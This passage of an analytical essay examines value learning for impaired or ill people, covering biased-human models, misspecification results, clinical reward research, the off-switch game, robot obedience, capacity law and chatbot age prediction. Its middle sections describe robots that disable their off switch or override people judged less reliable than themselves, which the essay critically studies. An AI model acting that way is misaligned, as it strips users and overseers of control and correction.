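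The system could ask the woman at home each morning how much she expects to enjoy an outing and, after she has been on one, how much she enjoyed it. If she forecasts −2.2 and afterwards reports +1, the difference is an estimate of her bias. Using that estimate still requires trusting the later report over the earlier one. She may also go out only on her better days, in which case her reports would exaggerate how much she would enjoy outings on other days.

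### Putting a known bias into the model

If psychologists have already described a bias, a designer can write it into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 today. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

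Some people foresee that temptation will change their choice, and others don't. In a small simulated town, Alice doesn't foresee it. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour suggests that she wants to eat at the café and expects to give in if she passes the doughnuts. Gamblers who ask a casino to ban them give the same kind of evidence, which a system that only counts casino visits will miss.

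The model can infer a preference for the option an agent chose less often. When an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to its preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues then showed routes like Alice's and Beth's to 120 people, who had already seen two episodes suggesting a taste for the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the short route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. The model's inferences therefore resemble onlookers' judgements, at least for choices about lunch. Onlookers may be worse at judging addiction or depression, because fewer of them have experience of these conditions and many are prejudiced about them.

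*More Than Irrational* (2025) similarly models irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. A woman with dementia who buys milk every day may have forgotten the five cartons in her fridge, but a system that assumes a normal memory would infer that she is very fond of milk. The paper acknowledges that its method assumes that both the person and the system know how the task works, and that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic behaviour.

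Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline because she underestimated how long the work would take. A system that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again. Similarly, the gambler may overrate his chances, care too little about next week's rent, or play to get away from an unhappy home, and each explanation implies different values.

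### Learning the bias from data

Since no list of biases will be complete, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed that the person is close to optimal. In the other, they first had the system observe the person in tasks with known rewards.

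They tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some were overconfident or overcautious about slipping into danger, and some looked only a few steps ahead. A neural network learned to imitate how these simulated people planned. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inexact planning worsened the results by much more than this gain. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. More powerful networks may reduce that loss, but they would not make the assumptions more accurate.

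Those assumptions fit illness badly, because the woman at home makes decisions about outings that are far from optimal. Learning from tasks with known rewards looks more promising, but a man who is careful with his grocery money may be reckless only at the slot machine. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that a system with a correct model of someone's irrationality could usually learn more about what they wanted than it could from a perfectly rational person, given enough data. They tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate reward functions in each. The result held for every kind except a distorted response to gains and losses, though only at some strengths of the bias.

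Errors can reveal a person's preferences, because a rational person may do the same thing whatever she wants. If she always drinks the tea she prefers, her choices don't show whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. If she makes random errors at β = 1, she picks tea 73% of the time when it is worth one unit more than coffee and 95% of the time when it is worth three units more. Systematic errors can also reveal preferences. In one driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whatever speed she likes, but a short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays in lane if she prefers to go slowly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) similarly shows that when people make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, more uncertain problems make it easier to learn how they weigh one kind of mistake against another.

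All this depends on modelling the person's bias correctly. When the system treated a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Knowing the type of bias but only roughly its strength was still better than assuming random error, which is encouraging because nobody will measure a patient's pessimism exactly. But the people were simulated, with one bias each, and many biases made behaviour less informative at extreme strengths. For example, if someone is so depressed that she never leaves the house, her behaviour doesn't show what she would enjoy outside it.

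### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred values become less accurate as the model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem on this question.

The discouraging theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any data, any model of the person and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose values the system gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of possible values allows. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, because the proof requires them to deviate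 from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

The encouraging theorem adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. Let θ be the numbers that define the reward function, with θ* the true ones and θ̃ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, and *c* reflects how sharply choices respond to values. If the model's error halves, so does the limit on the error in the inferred values.

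The assumption requires that, as something becomes more valuable to a person, an option they have become less likely to choose does not become more likely again. If raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that the assumption fails even in a simple navigation problem. It could also fail for a man with severe anxiety who is invited to a wedding. The more he cares about the couple, the less likely he is to stay at home, until he cares so much that the occasion frightens him and he stays at home after all. His absence could then mean that he cares very little or a great deal.

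Even when the theorem holds, its limit on the error may be too loose to be useful. Suppose the woman's true value for going out is +2.2, her β is −1, and the system assumes a β of 1 and considers values between −2.2 and +2.2. In this two-option case, *c* is 0.09. Under the model, someone with her values would go out on 90% of days, but she goes out on 10%, so the divergence is 1.76. The theorem then limits the squared error to 39, but the range of values already limits it to 19. Hong and colleagues' experiments, in grids and in a spacecraft-landing game that included real players, suggested that small errors in the model usually cause small errors in the inferred values, but the model's error about this woman is large.

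Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which modelling errors leave the conclusions unharmed when data is unlimited. They consider optimality, the Boltzmann model and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people pursue reward while keeping their actions as random as possible. By one standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward function agrees with the true one about the best course of action. A stricter standard requires it to rank every course of action correctly.

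| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best course of action right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong value of β, if the true β is positive |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

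The robustness that Kaufmann and colleagues attributed to the Boltzmann model therefore depends on the person choosing the best action more often than any other. Neither the gambler who would rather be at home nor the woman who would rather be out does this.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one, however close the assumed discount rate is to the real one. In 2023 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct result.

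For example, suppose the system assumes that a reward one step later is worth 0.98 of a reward now. It then cannot rule out a reward function that gives the gambler 980 points when he enters the arcade and takes away 1,000 when he leaves one step later, because at that rate the two cancel and don't affect his behaviour. If his real rate is 0.99, the later loss is worth 990 and he loses a net 10 points on each visit. The system could multiply both amounts by a thousand and still fit his behaviour, but the resulting penalty would outweigh everything he actually cares about. Reversing the signs would turn the penalty into a bonus. A person's discount rate is hard to measure even without addiction, which may change it.

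They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. If all the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are numerically close, even though they call for opposite behaviour. They add that nobody has established whether log-concavity usually holds. Their own theorems show what could go wrong but not how often it will, and they accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the worst cases. Hong and colleagues may well be right about ordinary biases, but neither paper offers protection when an illness makes someone usually choose the worse option.

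### What clinical research adds

Clinical researchers set the rewards themselves, so they can distinguish between different causes of the same outward behaviour more easily than a household robot can. A depressed person who does little may find rewards less satisfying, learn more slowly which actions bring them, or find effort more unpleasant.

Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, studied the first two possibilities. (Anhedonia is a reduced ability to feel or pursue pleasure.) They reanalysed 392 sessions of a task in which people judge whether a cartoon face has a short or a long mouth, and correct answers for one of the two earn money more often. Most people begin to favour the better-paid answer. A simple model of this learning updates the expected value *Q* of an answer after each reward *r*:

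$$Q \leftarrow Q + \varepsilon(\rho r - Q)$$

Here ε is the learning rate and ρ is the person's sensitivity to reward. Someone with a low ε takes longer to favour the better-paid answer but eventually favours it as strongly as anybody else, while someone with a low ρ never favours it that strongly. Depression and anhedonia reduced ρ more than they affected ε, while a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that imitates the brain chemical dopamine, showed the opposite pattern.

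Value learning has only begun to account for slow learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring imperfect people's values assume that their behaviour does not change over time. But the clinical model has the ambiguity of the Boltzmann rule it uses to turn expected values into choices. A low ρ could mean either that someone cares less about the money or that she chooses more erratically.

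In *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018) offered 39 patients, some of them apathetic, and 32 healthy people various sums of money for squeezing a handle with various degrees of force. They varied money and force independently, so they could see whether low reward or high effort put people off. Apathetic patients turned down more offers, mainly those with small rewards. Dopamine medication, by contrast, made patients more willing to work hard for large rewards. So in these patients, apathy looked more like a weak response to reward than a general aversion to effort.

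These distinctions affect what a system should do for the woman at home. If effort deters her, the system can order a taxi. If she is slow to learn that outings go well, more good outings may help. If she currently gets little pleasure from anything, the low value the system inferred accurately describes her present state, and the system has to determine whether that state is the right guide. It is unlikely to find out which explanation is true by watching whether she goes out, since it does not control how rewarding her outings are.

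Research on addiction goes further and separates wanting something from enjoying it. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction*, argue that different brain systems produce the two. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they show the same signs of pleasure at a sweet taste as before. Berridge and Robinson believe that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and its cues, so an addicted person may want it more and more without liking it more. If so, an accurate model of the gambler's choices could capture his cravings but be a poor guide to what he enjoys, and perhaps an even poorer guide to what he would want for himself on reflection.

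Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, and often stop when a doctor reduces the dose. This timing suggests that the drug caused the gambling, which a count of visits to the arcade would not show. Anyone who concludes that a patient doesn't really value gambling has to assume that he was a better judge of his own values before he took the drug. Most people would accept that assumption about a man who never gambled until he was sixty. It is much harder to apply to a woman who has been depressed since she was twelve, because it is unclear which earlier self would be the better judge.

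## When a system should obey a person it takes to be impaired

A system that overrates a person's abilities or judgement will misread what she wants. A more accurate model of her reduces that mistake, but it also creates a danger, because a system that rates her judgement low has less reason to obey her, even when she tells it to stop.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is unsure whether some action, such as moving her bed downstairs, would be good or bad for her. *U* is the action's value to her.

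The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her (for instance by disabling the switch), and she gets *U*. It can switch itself off, and she gets 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait, and then she either lets it go ahead and gets *U*, or switches it off and gets 0.

If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both cases, even if it is almost certain that she wants her bed moved. If her answer were unrelated to *U*, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

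The robot therefore has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain about what she wants and considers her a good enough judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the toddler's reasoning is limited, they think the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. They add that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. They do not discuss adults whose judgement is impaired, such as someone with early dementia or severe depression.

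### How good her judgement has to be

Suppose that moving the bed is worth +1 to her with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and that she judges it correctly with probability *q* in either case. The robot's two serious options are then worth

$$\text{acting at once: } 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4 \qquad \text{asking first: } 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

The robot asks only if *q* exceeds 0.7. At *q* = 0.6, asking is worth 0.3, so it moves the bed without consulting her.

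The threshold of 0.7 equals the robot's confidence that the move is a good idea, and the two match whenever that confidence, *p*, is above one half. Acting is then worth 2*p* − 1 and asking is worth *p* + *q* − 1, so the robot asks only if *q* is greater than *p*. A robot that is 95% sure will bypass someone who is right 94% of the time, whom few people would call impaired. Giving the robot more information about her raises the standard she must meet. Making it less certain than its evidence warrants would restore her control, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also makes the robot less useful to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance.

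The kind of mistake she makes also affects whether the robot asks her. If she approves every plan, good or bad, asking her is worth 0.4, the same as acting without asking, so the robot loses nothing by asking. If she is anxious and refuses half of the good plans as well as every bad one, asking her is worth 0.35, so the robot bypasses her even though she has never allowed anything harmful.

When the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

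$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which measures how much more willing she becomes as the action gets better for her. She makes a correction when she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from her corrections being related to *U*, and the second is the loss they would cause if she made them at random. If she avoids the things she would most enjoy, the first term may be negative, and then the robot has no reason to ask her, however uncertain it is.

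A robot that does not ask her cannot learn from her answers that it has underrated her. In the game, her decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide whether to act. A household robot could do this with medical records or a relative's opinion.

### When disobedience pays

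The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a series of orders, each of which the robot can carry out or replace with another action. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the weights from all the orders so far and then takes the action that scores best under its estimate. The "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward the inferring robot is expected to earn.

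They proved that if the robot has a correct model and makes the best use of the person's orders, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and does exactly as well only if the person never errs. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they call for the best available action. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually larger with people who err more, but takes longer to appear because their orders are noisier evidence. Taken by itself, this result would be a reason to disobey impaired people more than anyone else.

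But the result depends on the robot's model. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues varied how many of the relevant features the model contained. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it should have been, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Missing features made it less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, a care robot's model might include warmth, food and safety but not company. If a frail man orders the robot to take him through the rain to see a neighbour, no weighting of warmth, food and safety makes that trip the best option, so the robot refuses and wrongly treats his order as a mistake.

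They also propose a way for the robot to detect that it has the wrong features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If it often would not, the robot probably has the wrong features and should keep obeying. This check would protect the man who wants company, but it could not distinguish him from someone so confused that many of his orders serve no purpose, so the robot would keep obeying both.

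The effect of a wrong estimate of the person's reliability depends on how the robot learns. Both papers use β for the amount of noise, the inverse of the rationality parameter. One robot in the paper uses no prior beliefs about what people want and chooses the weights that make the orders most probable. It takes the same actions whatever positive β it assumes, because a different β only rescales the weights. Another robot combines the orders with a prior. This is the better method if the model is right, but the robot's actions can change with the β it assumes.

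Suppose 80% of the residents of a care home prefer their curtains closed at night, by one unit of value, and the rest prefer them open by the same amount. A new resident tells the robot to leave hers open. If the robot assumes β = 5, it becomes 97% sure that she wants them open, and it obeys. At β = 1, it is only 40% sure, so it closes them until she repeats the order. At β = 0.2, she has to give the order seven times. If it assumes β = −1, as it might for someone it believes to act against her own interests, each order makes it more confident that she wants the curtains closed.

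Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This advice seems especially sound for people whose lives differ from those the designers had in mind, since the model is more likely to lack features that matter to them. It is less convincing for very young children, and Milli and colleagues say that a car should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

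### Paternalism and the presumption of capacity

Paternalism is interference with someone's choices for her own good. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not substantially voluntary, for example because the person is confused or badly misinformed. It also permits temporary interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits overriding a competent adult's voluntary choices. Many people who object to the hard form accept the soft one.

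The robot in the off-switch game is a hard paternalist, because it will override competent adults whenever it is confident enough. A soft paternalist overrides people only when their judgement is poor, but the robot requires only that their judgement be poorer than its own. A defender could reply that the robot is only trying to get people what they themselves value. But a husband who cancels his wife's appointment because he is sure she will regret going is also trying to get her what she values, and he is still being paternalistic.

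In England and Wales, by contrast, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to assume that a person has decision-making capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice, judged for each particular decision. Chantler (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Assessing Mental Capacity*, explains that evidence can rebut this presumption. Others may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before they have taken all practicable steps to help her. If she lacks capacity, they must act in her best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would serve the same purpose.

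A robot that followed this presumption would ask the woman about her bed even at *q* = 0.6. If its estimates are right, it gives up 0.1 on average by asking. But if it has underrated her, asking may be better for her and also gives the robot a chance to discover its mistake.

Meeting the duty to help could improve her judgement, which the game treats as fixed. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest making sure the person is somewhere she feels comfortable, or involving an expert who can help her express her views. A robot might explain its plan with pictures, or wait until the morning if she gets confused in the evening. If this raised *q* from 0.6 to 0.8, asking would be worth 0.5, so even a robot that acts only on this calculation should help her whenever helping reduces that value by less than 0.1.

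### Can one number represent capacity?

Capacity varies between decisions and over time. Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide to the law, says assessors judge it for a specific decision at a particular time. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who cannot decide complex financial issues but can decide what to buy at the local shop.

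Giving each person a single β reverses the right answer in this example. In the Boltzmann-rational model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their noisy human as someone who occasionally errs in unimportant situations. Suppose β is 0.4, a purchase at the shop can gain or lose her one unit, and a financial decision can gain or lose her ten. The model predicts that she will be right about the shopping 60% of the time and about her finances 98% of the time. A robot that is 70% confident in its plan for each would overrule her on the shopping and defer to her on the finances.

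A designer could use a separate β for each kind of decision and perhaps for each time of day. That would be closer to the law, but the system would need enough evidence about each kind, and most people sell a house only once or twice.

A more serious problem is that a system usually estimates β from how well a person's choices match the values it attributes to her, so choices that look unwise lower its estimate of her judgement. Under the Act, an unwise decision is not enough to treat someone as unable to decide, because the test concerns how she reaches her decision. Two women may put their savings into the same risky business, one because she understands the risk and likes it, the other because she believes the money is safe and cannot follow an explanation of why it isn't. Their choices are identical, and in general choices alone cannot identify a person's bias.

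To apply the legal test, a system would have to do something like ask each woman to explain the investment in her own words. A chatbot could hold that conversation, but someone would first have to check that it doesn't mistake slow speech or a small vocabulary for a lack of understanding. Even an accurate result would differ from β, because a person who has capacity for a decision is allowed to make it badly, so the test has a yes-or-no answer while β is a matter of degree.

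### Adding the value of deciding for oneself

Another way to protect people is to keep the robot's calculation but count making their own decisions as part of what is good for them. If being asked and obeyed is worth an extra *v* to the woman, asking her about the bed is worth *q* − 0.3 + *v*, and the robot asks whenever *q* exceeds 0.7 − *v*. At *q* = 0.6, any *v* above 0.1 is enough. This has some appeal because *v* can differ between people and situations. Someone exhausted by illness may be glad not to be asked about every meal, and a robot could still pull a toddler out of the road.

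However, a fixed *v* protects her least when the stakes are high. If the bed matters ten times as much, acting is worth 4 and asking is worth 3 + *v*, so the robot asks only if *v* exceeds 1. Letting *v* grow with the stakes solves that problem, but the robot's choice still depends on how its confidence compares with her reliability. If *v* is a tenth of the stakes, a robot that is 95% sure still bypasses anyone who is right less than 85% of the time.

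The robot also has to find out how large *v* is. It could infer this from how strongly she insists on deciding, but if it treats her choices as unreliable, it will discount her insistence too. If the designer sets *v* instead, the designer decides how much her independence is worth. A badly written bonus could also encourage the robot to create needless decisions. If it earns *v* for every decision she makes, it can earn ten times as much by splitting one decision into ten, just as a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt can earn more by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

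A simpler way to avoid these problems is a rule that the robot must wait for her permission unless someone has established that she cannot make this particular decision, even with help. The robot would sometimes do worse by its own estimate, and its confidence in its plan would no longer matter. But the protection would depend on who assesses her capacity. If the robot did so itself, using its estimate of β, it could overrule her much as before. If it found that she lacked capacity, somebody would still have to decide for her.

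### Age prediction in chatbots

Chatbot developers already use age to infer something about users' competence, and change what the product allows accordingly. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system the company began rolling out in ChatGPT that January. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day the person is active and their stated age. OpenAI justifies the extra protections for these accounts by citing research on how teenagers differ in risk perception, impulse control, response to peers and emotional regulation.

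When OpenAI is not confident of someone's age, it applies the restrictions, which reverses the presumption in the Mental Capacity Act. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, says the system may also consider the general topics people discuss and may override the date of birth they gave at sign-up. Adults it misjudges can get the restrictions lifted by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. This intervention is mild compared with a robot disabling its off switch, because the account stays active and ChatGPT reduces material such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

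OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect", and neither page gives an error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that could mean 12 million young people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults were stuck in the teenage version. Some of them thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so misjudging 2% of the adults would restrict about 18 million people.

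In August 2026, OpenAI expanded the restricted version and named it ChatGPT for Teens. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, registered accounts as adults and then wrote as teenagers. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that they sent 982 prompts over a week, mentioned middle school, puberty and homework, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but no account moved to the teenage version. The prediction system relies partly on long-term patterns of use, so a longer test might have had a different result, but that would not help a 13-year-old much in the first week.

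Other chatbots have also failed to act after recognising a child. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. When messages stated an age or a school year, the chatbots estimated the user's age correctly 93 to 99% of the time. With indirect clues, such as a favourite cartoon, accuracy rose from 19 to 42% as the conversation went on. None blocked the users it had identified as children, although all five companies bar children under 13 (Google makes an exception for accounts supervised by a parent).

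Even a perfect estimate of age would be a crude measure of capacity. A 17-year-old may be able to handle a violent novel and still be at risk from advice about crash diets. The Indian Express reports that Common Sense Media's testers could not detect a meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated 13- and 17-year-olds. But a company cannot assess hundreds of millions of people one decision at a time, and users can at least understand and challenge an age limit of 18.

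A system that enforces an age limit can also mistake disabled adults for children. In the audit, the prompts for the youngest children were misspelt messages about simple sums and cartoons, while those for adults included requests for help negotiating a salary and cooking for a family of four. A man with a learning disability might well misspell a message about his favourite cartoon. If a system took this as a sign that he was a child, he would have to prove his age with a selfie or an identity card before it treated him as an adult.

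## Preferences formed under dependence

Suppose a system has an exact model of what a care-home resident can do, allows for her biases and follows her instructions. She says she would rather stay in than go into town, and she means it. When she moved in, she liked going into town, but the home had no staff to take her, and after some months she stopped wanting to go. The system has inferred her preference correctly, but she might never have formed it if she had not depended on the home.

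### From few options to few wants

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to restricted options. The social theorist Jon Elster modelled the idea on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, explains that on accounts like Elster's, the problem is how the fox changed his mind. He didn't notice himself doing it, and his new opinion may not fit his other beliefs about fruit. If he had admitted the grapes were out of reach and deliberately cultivated a taste for sweeter fruit lower down, his preference would not count as adaptive.

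The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people in much worse situations. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone hungry, ill and without shelter may still be happy after having "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen's best-known evidence, which Begon recounts, is how widows and widowers in India described their health in 1944, after the Bengal famine. The widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illness, but only 2.5% called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A programme that distributed medical care in proportion to these answers would have given widowers about 19 times as much per head as widows.

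Value learning could make such an adjustment permanent. A person with few options comes to want little else, and the system correctly infers this and then supplies few options. Suppose that when the resident arrives, a weekly trip to town is worth one unit more to her than staying in. Assume for simplicity that this difference falls by 0.2 for each month without trips and rises by 0.2 for each month with them, within limits of +1 and −1.

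A system installed after three months finds that she values trips at +0.4 and arranges them, and three months later the value is back at +1. A system installed after eight months finds a value of −0.6 and arranges no trips, and the value falls to −1. Both systems measure her preference accurately every month and give her what she prefers, and she might rate them equally highly. Whether she spends her last years going out or staying in depends on when the home bought the system. Correcting the choice set would not help, because she turns the trip down even when someone offers it.

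### Which adapted preferences to discount

Everyone's wants adjust to what is possible, and most of this adjustment is harmless. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of people who once dreamed of being the world's best opera singer. It is often good that they stop wanting this, whether or not they notice the change. She therefore judges a preference by its content rather than by how the person came to have it.

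Nussbaum's standard comes from the capability approach, a theory she and Sen developed, in which justice requires giving people real opportunities to do and be certain things. She lists the opportunities, or central capabilities, that she thinks a flourishing life needs, such as bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments. If someone has become used to living without one of them and says she doesn't want it, Nussbaum does not count this as evidence that people can do without it. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), she accepts that her list includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves.

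Nussbaum defends this using the example of educational videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show women a wider range of options. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, nobody would say that the videos had corrected the women's preferences. She concludes that people who approve of the videos already believe that self-respect and earning one's own living are good.

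A care system that followed Nussbaum would keep offering the trip to town, whether or not the resident currently wanted it. It would not make her go, because capability theorists, Begon notes, generally let people decide whether to use an opportunity. What the system offers would then no longer depend on what it infers, which would break the loop in the care home. But somebody has to list the opportunities to protect, and Begon describes how Nussbaum's method can become circular. The list is supposed to rest on agreement among people with reliable preferences, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours what is on the list.

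Philosopher Serene Khader, who wrote a 2011 book on adaptive preferences, uses a more tentative test. She asks whether a preference conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, whether the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and whether she would probably change it after reflection under better conditions. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader argues that public institutions should intervene in such cases through a "deliberative perfectionist approach". It is perfectionist because it relies on a view of what makes a life go well, and deliberative because the people concerned help decide what should change.

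Khader also denies that people with these preferences must be reasoning badly. A widow with too little food may go hungry so that her children can eat, either because she cares more about them or because she will need them to look after her later. Begon uses this case to separate two meanings of "adaptive". Some adaptive preferences, like the fox's, are a poor guide to the person's own interests, while others, like the widow's, are a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The distinction matters for value learning because an assistant that works for the widow may be right to help her feed her children first, but a system that distributes food across a district should not treat her choice as evidence that she needs less.

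### The reply from philosophers of disability

Many disabled people say their lives are good, and others often explain this as making the best of a bad situation. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to applying Nussbaum's test to such people. Suppose a deaf man says he is content without hearing. On Barnes's reading, as Begon sets it out, Nussbaum's list includes the use of the senses, so the man lacks something essential and his preference for his own life must be adaptive. This discounts his testimony by assuming that hearing is essential to a good life, even though his testimony is evidence on that question.

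The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* warns that a definition of disability that includes harm can't be used to investigate whether disability lowers well-being. *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (Stramondo, 2021) argues that neither of the most common accounts of adaptive preference, one based on autonomy and one on well-being, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

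Barnes would still discount preferences that people form under social wrongs, such as a kidnap victim's wish to stay with the kidnapper, but not those that reflect a person's intrinsic traits. Being gay can make life harder, yet nobody should dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay as a coping mechanism, and Barnes thinks the same is true of disability. She limits her argument to physical and sensory disabilities, so it does not settle how to interpret the contentment of someone with a profound cognitive disability.

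Begon agrees that dismissing disabled people's preferences wholesale would be insulting, but thinks Barnes reads the list too narrowly. A person can use their senses without using all five, and someone who can neither see nor hear may still experience a great deal through touch. When deaf people lack central capabilities, it is usually because schools, employers and public services are designed for people who hear. Few disabled people say they value this exclusion, even if they value the way they experience the world. A system can therefore believe a deaf man who says he does not miss music without inferring that he is happy to go without an interpreter at the hospital.

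Begon's own test is what opportunities the person had. A monk who gave up comforts he could have kept has a reliable preference for an austere life, whereas a woman who was never allowed any comforts may not. This avoids Nussbaum's circle, because people must have had the opportunity but need not value it. However, Begon states the condition in two ways that give different answers about the care-home resident. Her preference is suspect under one because she lacked the opportunity to go into town when she formed it, but reliable under the other because she had experienced such trips before.

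The test also disadvantages people whose impairment itself removes a central capability, as in Begon's examples of chronic pain and severe paralysis. Begon would not use their contentment as evidence about which capabilities are central, but insists that excluding it does not imply they are irrational. But a woman paralysed from birth knows what life is like without movement, and most of the people who would decide that movement is essential do not. It is unclear why her inexperience of movement should disqualify her if their inexperience of paralysis does not disqualify them.

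### Evidence that could distinguish the cases

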